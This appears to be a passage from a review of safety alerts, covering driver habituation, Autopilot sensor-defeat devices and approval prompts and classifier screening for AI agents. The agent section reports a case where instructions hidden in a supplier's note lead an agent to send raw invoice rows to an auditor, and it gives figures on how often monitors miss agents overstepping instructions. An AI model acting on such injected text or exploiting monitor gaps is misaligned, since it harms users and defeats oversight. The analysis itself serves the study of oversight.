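One remedy is to let operators check whether an alert is true. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave participants access to the data behind the alarm, and participants left far fewer alarms unanswered. Making the check more laborious didn't remove the benefit, but giving participants another task did affect it. Checking takes time from other work, and a fast-moving danger may leave no time for it. A driver, though, checks a collision warning by looking at the road, so even a false alarm can briefly restore attention.

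*Likelihood alerts* show how likely a danger is, such as amber for possible and red for probable. Operators can respond to a red alert immediately and finish what they are doing before answering an amber one. Earlier studies had found some benefit, but Wickens and Colcombe found none overall. With the higher threshold, pilots tracked slightly worse when the alert had three levels instead of two. With the lower threshold, visual three-level alerts slowed their responses when tracking was difficult, perhaps because interpreting the extra level takes effort that a busy pilot can't spare.

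Operators may also learn to ignore amber alerts. In the second experiment with pilots, the system gave an amber alert for 10 of the 43 real conflicts and no alert for another 3. A pilot who acted only on red would have had no effective warning of 30 percent of the conflicts, compared with 7 percent for a pilot who acted on both colours.

*Context filters* suppress alerts in situations that usually produce false ones. Subaru's system gives no distraction alerts while the turn signal is on or the car is in reverse, since drivers then have good reason to look sideways or behind. The turn-signal filter works only if drivers signal, and Cox and colleagues think many of the owners who got alerts while changing lanes had not signaled. One observational study found that only about half of drivers signal when they change lanes. The filter also suppresses alerts for drivers who read a phone with the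 turn signal on.

A designer can also reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold or waiting longer before the first one. In the earlier table, the strict threshold produces 95 percent fewer false alarms than the middle one but misses 221 more dangers in every 1,000. A car that allows a longer glance away from the road before alerting the driver annoys fewer drivers but warns inattentive ones later.

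Making the first alert gentler avoids some of that loss. Cox and colleagues suggest that cars begin with a vibration and sound a chime only after repeated lapses or when the driver seems to be asleep. They note that drivers used lane departure systems more as carmakers moved from sounds to vibration, though other changes also contributed. Vibration reduces the harm from each false alarm, even though it doesn't make the alert more accurate, so the designer can keep a threshold loose enough to catch most lapses. As with any escalation, drivers who miss the first alert get an effective one later.

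## Habituation, learned timing and evasion

Even an alert that is always right can lose its effect if an operator gets it often enough. Engineers and accident investigators tend to call this "habituation", but they use the word for at least five different problems. Each needs its own remedy, and some of the remedies conflict.

### Five reasons for a poor response

*Habituation* in the strict sense is a weakening response to a stimulus because of its repetition. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain how psychologists think it works. When people first meet a stimulus, they form a mental model of it. They unconsciously compare later stimuli with that model and respond less when the two match. A stimulus that doesn't match gets their attention again. A familiar stimulus also regains some or all of their attention after a rest, because the model fades.

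*Automatic responding* means answering an alert by habit, without taking in what it means. The response is often fast and reliable, so it can look like the opposite of habituation. Some Italian train drivers, for example, kept a finger on the acknowledgement button so they could silence each alert as soon as it sounded.

With *learned timing*, operators have paid close attention to the alert and know when it comes or how long they can leave it unanswered, so they fit other activities around it. An example of *justified distrust* is a nurse's reaction to monitors that mostly give false alarms. *Deliberate defeat* means stopping the device from working as designed, by switching it off or giving its sensor a false signal.

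| Problem | Observation that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response weakens with repetition, and recovers after a rest or an unfamiliar stimulus | Fewer alerts, or alerts that vary in appearance |
| Automatic responding | Operators answer promptly but don't notice when the alert's content changes | A response that depends on the content |
| Learned timing | Operators act just before a deadline, or go back to what they were doing as soon as the alert ends | Unpredictable timing, and consequences for repeated alerts even if the operator answers them |
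| Justified distrust | The response rate follows the share of alerts that are true | Fewer false alarms, or a quick way to check |
| Deliberate defeat | The device is off, or its sensor reports an attentive operator when a different sensor does not | A second kind of sensor, and action against people who sell defeat devices |

A designer who picks the wrong explanation for an operator's behavior can make things worse. Shortening the interval between reminders leaves less time for other activities but increases repetition. A louder alert may regain the attention of an operator who has habituated, but one who distrusts the alert for good reason will only find it more annoying and may look for a way to turn it off.

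Researchers often can't tell whether they have measured habituation or automatic responding. Vance and colleagues summarise an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others (2013), who showed people a dialog message repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Vance and colleagues list both as studies of habituation, but people who keep dismissing a message without noticing that it has changed are also responding automatically.

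The same ambiguity affects an older experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in which the option buttons on a security warning appeared in random positions. In risky situations, people ignored this warning less often than a conventional one. The researchers attributed the difference to reduced habituation. But moving the buttons also prevents people from clicking out of habit, so they have to read the labels even if the warning no longer catches their attention.

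### Computer warnings in the brain scanner

Computer security warnings are useful for studying habituation because researchers can repeat them exactly and control their appearance. An early brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in visual processing centres dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice, and fell further with more exposures.

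Vance and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, followed the decline over a working week. On each of five consecutive days, fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour and looked at 260 images for three seconds each. Some were ordinary software screens. The rest were 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day, and participants rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were *polymorphic*, which means that they changed their appearance, by gaining a warning symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing larger as they appeared.

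The researchers measured brain activity and counted *fixations*, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. People who already know an image tend to look at fewer parts of it. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Each day's session also included software screens the participants had never seen, so the researchers could separate habituation from general tiredness.

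Attention to warnings recovered only partly after a night without them. People made an estimated 0.76 fewer fixations on a warning the fourth time they saw it in a day than the first time. By the next day they had recovered 0.37, or roughly half. In the brain scans, recovery was no longer significant on the fifth day.

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. Fixations on the varied warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly over the week. The response to varied warnings did not recover any better overnight than the response to unchanged ones.

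The experiment had fifteen people look at hundreds of images in a scanner, which is very different from supervising a machine. It also measured only how they looked at the warnings, not whether they obeyed them. An experienced user can recognise a warning at a glance and still respond correctly, so fewer fixations could just mean that people had become more efficient.

### Warnings on people's own phones

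Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students to find out whether people also stop obeying repeated warnings. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose, install and rank three apps from an online store on their own Android phones. The researchers ran the store but told the students that they had nothing to do with it.

Before each installation, the store displayed a warning listing the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and just over a third of them included a forbidden permission.

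The warning always looked the same for 55 of the students and changed each time for the other 47. The store introduced different designs for the varied warning every four days. Both groups began by rejecting 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the unchanging warning rejected 55 percent, while those who saw the varied one rejected 76 percent.

This is a large benefit from an easy change, and the experiment is more convincing than the scanner study because it recorded what people did on their own phones. But it doesn't prove that habituation caused the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so some may have decided that the warnings weren't worth obeying. Rejecting an app also meant finding another one, which probably became more tedious over the weeks.

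Vance and colleagues answer that students with the varied warning had the same harmless experience, yet kept obeying it more. That is a good reason to attribute the 21-point difference between the groups to the warning's appearance. But obedience in the varied group also fell by 11 points, and distrust or boredom could explain that drop as well as habituation could. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variety.

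The result may not apply directly to drivers or ships' officers. The students were already looking at the screen when the warning appeared, because they had just tapped a download button, whereas an attention reminder has to reach someone who may be looking elsewhere. A reminder that alternates between several sounds, for instance, might still help, but these experiments did not test varied reminders of this kind.

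Varying the most urgent alerts would be risky. The Helios crew misunderstood a horn that had two meanings, and an alarm with several sounds could similarly delay operators while they work out what it means. It seems safer to vary the mild reminders that operators get every day and keep the rare emergency alarm the same.

### Looking for habituation in a locomotive cab

Train drivers can get dozens of alerts an hour, which makes the cab a good place to look for habituation. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study funded by the US Federal Railroad Administration. Nine experienced train drivers each spent four to six hours driving a simulated freight train along a 300-mile route. The researchers treated the first session as a trial run and analysed the other eight.

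The study relied on a test that separates habituation from fatigue, since either could make a driver respond more and more slowly to an alert over several hours. An unfamiliar sound interrupts habituation, so just after hearing one, a habituated driver should respond faster to the familiar alert, while a tired driver should still respond slowly.

Ozdemir and colleagues played two unfamiliar tones at intervals during the drive and asked the drivers to press a separate button whenever they heard one. The familiar alert was the *alerter*, the American periodic response device. The researchers compared how quickly drivers pressed the alerter button just before and just after an unfamiliar tone.

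| Response to the alerter | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Last one before an unfamiliar tone | 68 | 3.52 s |
| First one after an unfamiliar tone | 66 | 3.75 s |
| All others | 154 | 3.68 s |

If the drivers had habituated, they should have been slower before the tones than after them. On average they were slightly faster before the tones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the eight drivers were faster after the tones, as habituation would predict, and five were slower. Ozdemir and colleagues concluded that they had not observed habituation and suggested that fatigue might be the greater risk. The evidence for fatigue is no better, since it rests largely on the same small difference.

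A laptop tone meant to remind the experimenter to act as the dispatcher accidentally spoiled the test, because the drivers could hear it over the radio. Several of them mistook it for a test tone and pressed the button. Including these reminders, each driver got about 20 unfamiliar tones, or one every 12 to 18 minutes. If unfamiliar tones interrupt habituation, the drivers had little time to habituate between them.

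The drivers were also unusually alert. They were driving an unfamiliar route, under operating rules most of them didn't normally use, while researchers watched. Two said they had felt more attentive than usual. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and recommend repeating the test on real trains with drivers on their regular routes.

The response times also may not measure habituation to sound, which the study set out to examine. The simulator's alerter began with a silent on-screen countdown and made a sound only after five seconds. Drivers pressed the button after 3.66 seconds on average. If the researchers timed them from the start of the countdown, as their description suggests, the average response came before any sound.

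The drivers averaged more than 17 years' experience, so they may have habituated to alerters long before the study, leaving little further decline to detect in one day. Response times also can't show whether drivers are responding automatically, because those who press the button by reflex may be the fastest. The pilot is a useful trial of a method, but it gives almost no reason to think that train drivers don't habituate.

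### Fourteen new Tesla drivers

Learned timing takes longer to study because operators need time to learn it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, another joint IIHS and MIT project, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month.

Autopilot relied on a torque sensor in the steering wheel. Its first alert was silent and appeared on the central screen as a small icon of two grey hands on a wheel, a text message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and a tone sounded within about 15 seconds. Two tones followed, and then a continuous tone with the slowdown and lockout. Until then, the driver could end the sequence by moving the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

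The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. All but 72 alerts ended in the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
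| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage alerts became 26 percent more frequent (95% confidence interval 15 to 38), and escalated alerts became 64 percent less frequent (23 to 83). The researchers also coded video of the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after each alert. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner.

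The favourable interpretation is that the drivers learned to respond to the alerts. They let fewer alerts escalate, ended the first stage slightly sooner, and were almost never locked out by the end. Mueller told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior".

The other interpretation is that drivers learned how long they could attend to something else. Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in which drivers replaced long periods of disengagement with shorter, more frequent ones.

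The estimated alert rates favour this second reading. Multiplied by the average alert lengths, they imply that drivers spent about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles with an alert on the screen in week 1 and about 17 minutes in week 4, even though there were fewer escalations. Over the same period, if the alerts with usable video are typical, alerts that came when the driver had no hands on the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while those that came when the driver had a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142.

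In the first week, most alerts went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it hard enough for the sensor. Of the nine lockouts with usable video, eight began with a hand already on the wheel. Some early escalations may therefore have happened because drivers new to the system had not yet learned what the sensor required. This also weakens the favourable reading, since getting better at satisfying the sensor doesn't show that drivers became more attentive.

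The study supports the claim that drivers learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel better than the claim that they learned how long they could look away. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points around first-stage alerts, but glances at the central screen fell by 8, so the share of time spent looking at the road can't have changed much.

The drivers probably did not learn the timing in seconds either. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that drivers develop "internal timers" for when reminders will start. A driver with an accurate internal timer could nudge the wheel just before each alert was due, so alerts would become rarer. Here they became more common, and drivers took as long as ever to put a hand back on the wheel. Many seem to have waited for the alert icon before responding. Some may also have nudged the wheel early, but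 the study would have missed this because it examined video only around alerts.

The silent alert, which was meant to make drivers supervise the road, also drew some of their attention away from it for about three seconds. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before a first-stage alert, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. Most of the difference went to the central screen, where the message was.

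One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and three others for the remaining four, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects one person's behavior. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during a trip in which they had been locked out, two of them within two seconds. They may not have seen or understood the message, which would make the lockout less effective as a deterrent.

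Fourteen people, 12 of them men, are too few to represent Tesla owners. They were new to both the car and Autopilot, and their behavior might have kept changing after a month. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, which did not use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. Poor light and sunglasses made glances impossible to code for about a third of first-stage alerts and more than half of escalated ones. The study had no comparison group without reminders and did not measure crashes.

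IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure. Longer lapses of attention carry a greater crash risk, so replacing them with shorter ones could help. But short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to track drivers' gaze throughout each trip and compare the total time spent looking away from the road, the length of each look away, and how long drivers watched the road in between.

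Mueller and colleagues suggest giving alerts earlier and escalating them faster. They also suggest taking account of how often a driver has triggered alerts, how far the alerts escalated, and what the driver did afterwards. Using this history seems more promising than faster escalation, but neither makes much sense without a better sensor. With a torque sensor, both would penalise people who hold the wheel lightly, since drivers in the study had a hand on the wheel at the start of half of all first-stage alerts.

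### Devices that defeat the sensor

In about 3 percent of the alerts, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand. The sensor registers this movement even though it breaks the rule, but the driver still has to notice each alert and respond. Some companies have sold products that make the car register a driver's hands when there are none, so the driver no longer has to notice or respond to alerts.

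According to NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory*, the regulator sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2018 to a company that marketed such a product as a way to reduce Autopilot's "nag". NHTSA treats these accessories as motor vehicle equipment, which gives it authority over their sellers. Drivers could still improvise a device at home even if sales were banned, so carmakers also need a way to detect the false signal.

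The most direct way to detect evasion is to add a second type of sensor. If the steering wheel sensor detects a hand while a camera shows both hands in the driver's lap, the wheel signal is probably false. An eye-tracking camera makes a false signal at the wheel much less useful, because the driver must still look at the road to avoid an alert. Drivers can block a camera, but the car can detect that and end the assistance.

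Drivers have different reasons for buying a defeat device. Someone who gets an alert every few miles while holding the wheel has a genuine complaint, and a touch sensor that detects a relaxed hand would remove much of the motive. Someone who wants to watch a film or sleep will try to defeat the better sensor too. Lockout deters neither driver while the device is working, because the car registers hands on the wheel and never starts the alerts that lead to a lockout.

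## Approval requests for AI agents

An AI agent that needs approval for an action stops until its user answers, unlike a car, which keeps moving while its driver ignores an alert. The agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It proposes one *tool call* after another, for instance to read a file, run a program or send a message. Software around the model checks each call against a set of rules. If the rules neither allow nor block the call, the software shows it to the user and carries it out only if the user approves.

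Developers differ on which actions an agent must ask permission to take. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, could by default read files freely but had to ask before changing them or running most commands. Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, works without asking inside a *sandbox*, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It asks when it needs to go beyond those limits, and users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

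### What a click on "approve" establishes

Clicking on an approval request shows that the user was present and responded. These requests are safer than a train's vigilance device in one respect, because the agent waits while the user is away or asleep. But waiting also holds up the work, which gives the user a reason to answer quickly. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

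A user who approves a request may not have read it, and reading it may not be enough to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

An approval prompt can leave out information the user needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user could read the prompt closely and still approve the request.

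### Published approval rates

The figures that developers have published count different things, and the companies' own figures have no independent check.

| What was counted | Approved | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission prompts, earlier figure (self-reported) | 93% | Not stated |
| Claude Code's permission prompts, August 2026 (self-reported) | 97% | Not stated |
| Plans that Claude Code presented for approval (self-reported) | 61% | Not stated |
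| Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, judged by an AI model (self-reported) | 99.1% | OpenAI's internal use; number not stated |

The 93 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 97 percent figure and the figure for plans come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives the number of prompts, the number of users or the period covered, so the two rates don't establish a trend. The Codex figure, from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), describes a reviewing model, not people's approval rate.

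The rates also exclude every action that users have allowed to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

Users become more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those with about 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

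Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the work instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise without any increase in attention, because users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt to stop a step that a new user could simply reject. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases). In 17 percent of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

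Of 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A single approval rate may therefore combine quick approvals of routine requests with careful review of a few others.

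### Does a high rate show inattention?

Anthropic argues that a 97 percent approval rate suggests many users click reflexively. The inference is weak, because a careful user also approves nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. Let b be the share of requests that the user ought to reject, g the share of good requests approved, and m the share of bad ones approved. Then:

approval rate = (1 − b)g + bm

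When bad requests are rare, the approval rate barely distinguishes a perfect reviewer from a user who approves everything without reading it. A perfect reviewer approves every good request and no bad ones, which means approving 99 percent of requests if one in 100 is bad, and 99.9 percent if one in 1,000 is bad. The user who never reads anything approves 100 percent.

A very high approval rate is compatible with scrutiny. The model that assesses every Codex request approves 99.1 percent of them, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. The comparison shows nothing further, because the two products generate different requests. Users reject 39 percent of plans, but that doesn't settle whether they scrutinize the commands they approve. A user can reject a plan simply to get a different approach, while most single commands leave little to disagree with.

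A better test is to plant a bad request, as airports do with fake threats. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

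This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The fall during sessions could also be partly because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with automatic screening.

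Decision time is another possible measure. A user who approves a long command within half a second of its appearing can't have read it carefully. A slow answer is weaker evidence of attention, because the user may have been doing something else. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds and still approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognised as unsafe only from earlier steps, which that prompt didn't show. A planted request can therefore identify inattention only if the user could tell from the screen that it was unsafe. Asking users afterwards what they had approved would also help to distinguish those who didn't read the request from those who didn't understand it.

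### Asking only about consequential actions

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about harmless actions. In Claude Code's newer *auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, because programmers can inspect and undo such edits with version control. The users Salerno and colleagues surveyed would probably accept this, since 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. However, someone must decide in advance which actions need approval, and a rule that permits messages to the auditor would let the invoice rows through.

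Fewer prompts should also leave users more attention for each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

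| | Prompts per person | Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Screening removed almost half the approval prompts without hiding any of the seven unrequested actions, but people didn't reject more of those actions. People with standing rules blocked significantly fewer of them than people who decided every time, a difference of 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The people with standing rules had set 81 percent of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they usually approved the action.

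Not all of the approvals were mistakes. Among people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from reducing prompts over a working day with hundreds of them. But it is evidence against assuming that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining requests.

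### Confining the agent

A sandbox reduces the need for approval by limiting the damage an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which folders the agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact. Anthropic says both limits are necessary, since an agent with open network access could send out private files. The company reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 actions in an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI stayed within the sandbox.

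Confinement has the great advantage of working whether or not the user is paying attention, like a train that brakes automatically at a stop signal. But it takes work to set up, and Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. An agent can still damage anything inside the limits, and the user has to judge requests to cross them.

### Letting a classifier screen requests

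Auto mode gives most of those remaining judgements to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to block an action. In Anthropic's original version, a quick check, instructed to err toward blocking, looked at each action, and a slower check reconsidered any that the first had flagged. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not persuade it to approve an action. A blocked agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user.

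The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent, but they also missed more actions that should have been blocked. They let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. Because there were so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

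In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. This classifier is unlikely to have scored well by blocking too much, because its rate of wrongly blocked actions in the other test was low.

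Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its engineers wrote that switching to the original version of auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully.

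OpenAI's equivalent reduces interruptions further. Of the 720 Codex actions that left the sandbox in the sample above, the reviewing model denied seven, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, so the user got three questions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that the model caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but caution that it does not guarantee security.

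AI screening of approval requests brings back Bainbridge's problem. A user who gets three questions in 10,000 actions has little idea what the agent was doing when one arrives, and little practice at answering. The user may also be unable to inspect the screening. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and also looked at commercial agents, which tended to offer AI screening as the only alternative to constant requests. Users could not always control that screening.

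### Showing the effect of an action

Approval prompts can also give users more information for judging a request. Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
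| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design tells the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user has to compare this with the original instruction. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. Stating the effect added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so there may be no further gain.

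The fuller prompt takes about 17 seconds longer than the short one, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts, so it is practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval. People using it also rejected 14 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, if only one request in 100 were unsafe, about 19 of every 20 rejections would stop legitimate work. People would probably reject fewer requests if unsafe ones were that rare, but they might also catch a smaller share of the unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues add that a confident but wrong summary could mislead users, so each statement needs a link to its evidence.

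### Reviewing the work afterwards

Just over half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they prefer to let the agent finish and then check the result. A summary of what the agent changed lets users review a whole task at a convenient moment instead of interrupting it hundreds of times.

Later review can't undo an email or a payment. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and other software, and estimates that 0.8 percent were irreversible. An agent that acts thousands of times a day would still take such actions often, so they need approval beforehand. Summaries of an agent's work also need testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence. The developers have not reported in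 their posts how many bad actions users catch in later review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but an ordinary programming assistant generally would not.

The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

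An approval prompt could help meet these requirements, since it gives the overseer a chance to stop an action. But Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system and intervene, and a record of clicks doesn't show that they can do either. Being aware of over-reliance doesn't necessarily prevent it, either. In a study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an obstacle even though their training had explicitly told them that the car would not detect it. Measuring how many planted errors users catch would give a provider better evidence of effective oversight.

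The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, it usually requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from selling agents that run without interruption, but the result with its paid testers supports the argument.

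These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

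## Whether attention alerts have reduced accidents

To find out whether alerts prevent accidents, researchers have to count real accidents and estimate how many more there would have been without the alerts. Carmakers can't stage collisions to test this, whereas the seller of an AI agent can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many its users reject.

### What would show prevention

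Suppose one group of people drives cars that have an alert, and a comparable group drives the same cars without it. The first group has c₁ crashes in m₁ miles, and the second has c₀ crashes in m₀ miles. The share of crashes that the alert prevents is then:

share prevented = 1 − (c₁ / m₁) / (c₀ / m₀)

A drop in crashes may mean only that people drove less, so researchers need to know the mileage or hours of use. They also need a comparable group without the alert, because careful people may have bought the cars that have it, or the roads may have become safer in the meantime. Random assignment deals with both problems. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare the same model with and without the alert and adjust for drivers' ages and where they live.

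The mileage should also include driving with the automation off. If a lockout keeps the least attentive drivers from using the automation, the crash rate with the automation on will fall, even if those drivers crash just as often when they drive without it.

A study of whether an alert reduces crashes has to be very large because crashes are so rare. The table shows how many crashes the study needs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, if the groups with and without the alert drive the same total distance. The mileage is based on an assumed rate of one crash per million miles without the alert, a round figure chosen for illustration.

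| True reduction in crashes | Crashes without the alert | Crashes with the alert | Miles driven by each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 49 million |
| 20% | 355 | 284 | 355 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 | 1.5 billion |
| 5% | 6,120 | 5,820 | 6.1 billion |

Crashes are too rare for a small study to show whether alerts prevent them. IIHS and MIT followed 14 new Tesla drivers, who drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on in a month. At one crash per million miles, the group would be expected to have about 0.01 crashes. Researchers therefore measure glances and reaction times, which an alert can change within seconds.

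An improvement in these measures may not lead to fewer crashes. Reminders got drivers on Volvo's test track to watch the road, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. Alerts can also change behavior in ways that a short experiment doesn't record. A driver who trusts the alerts to work may use the automation more often, or on harder roads.

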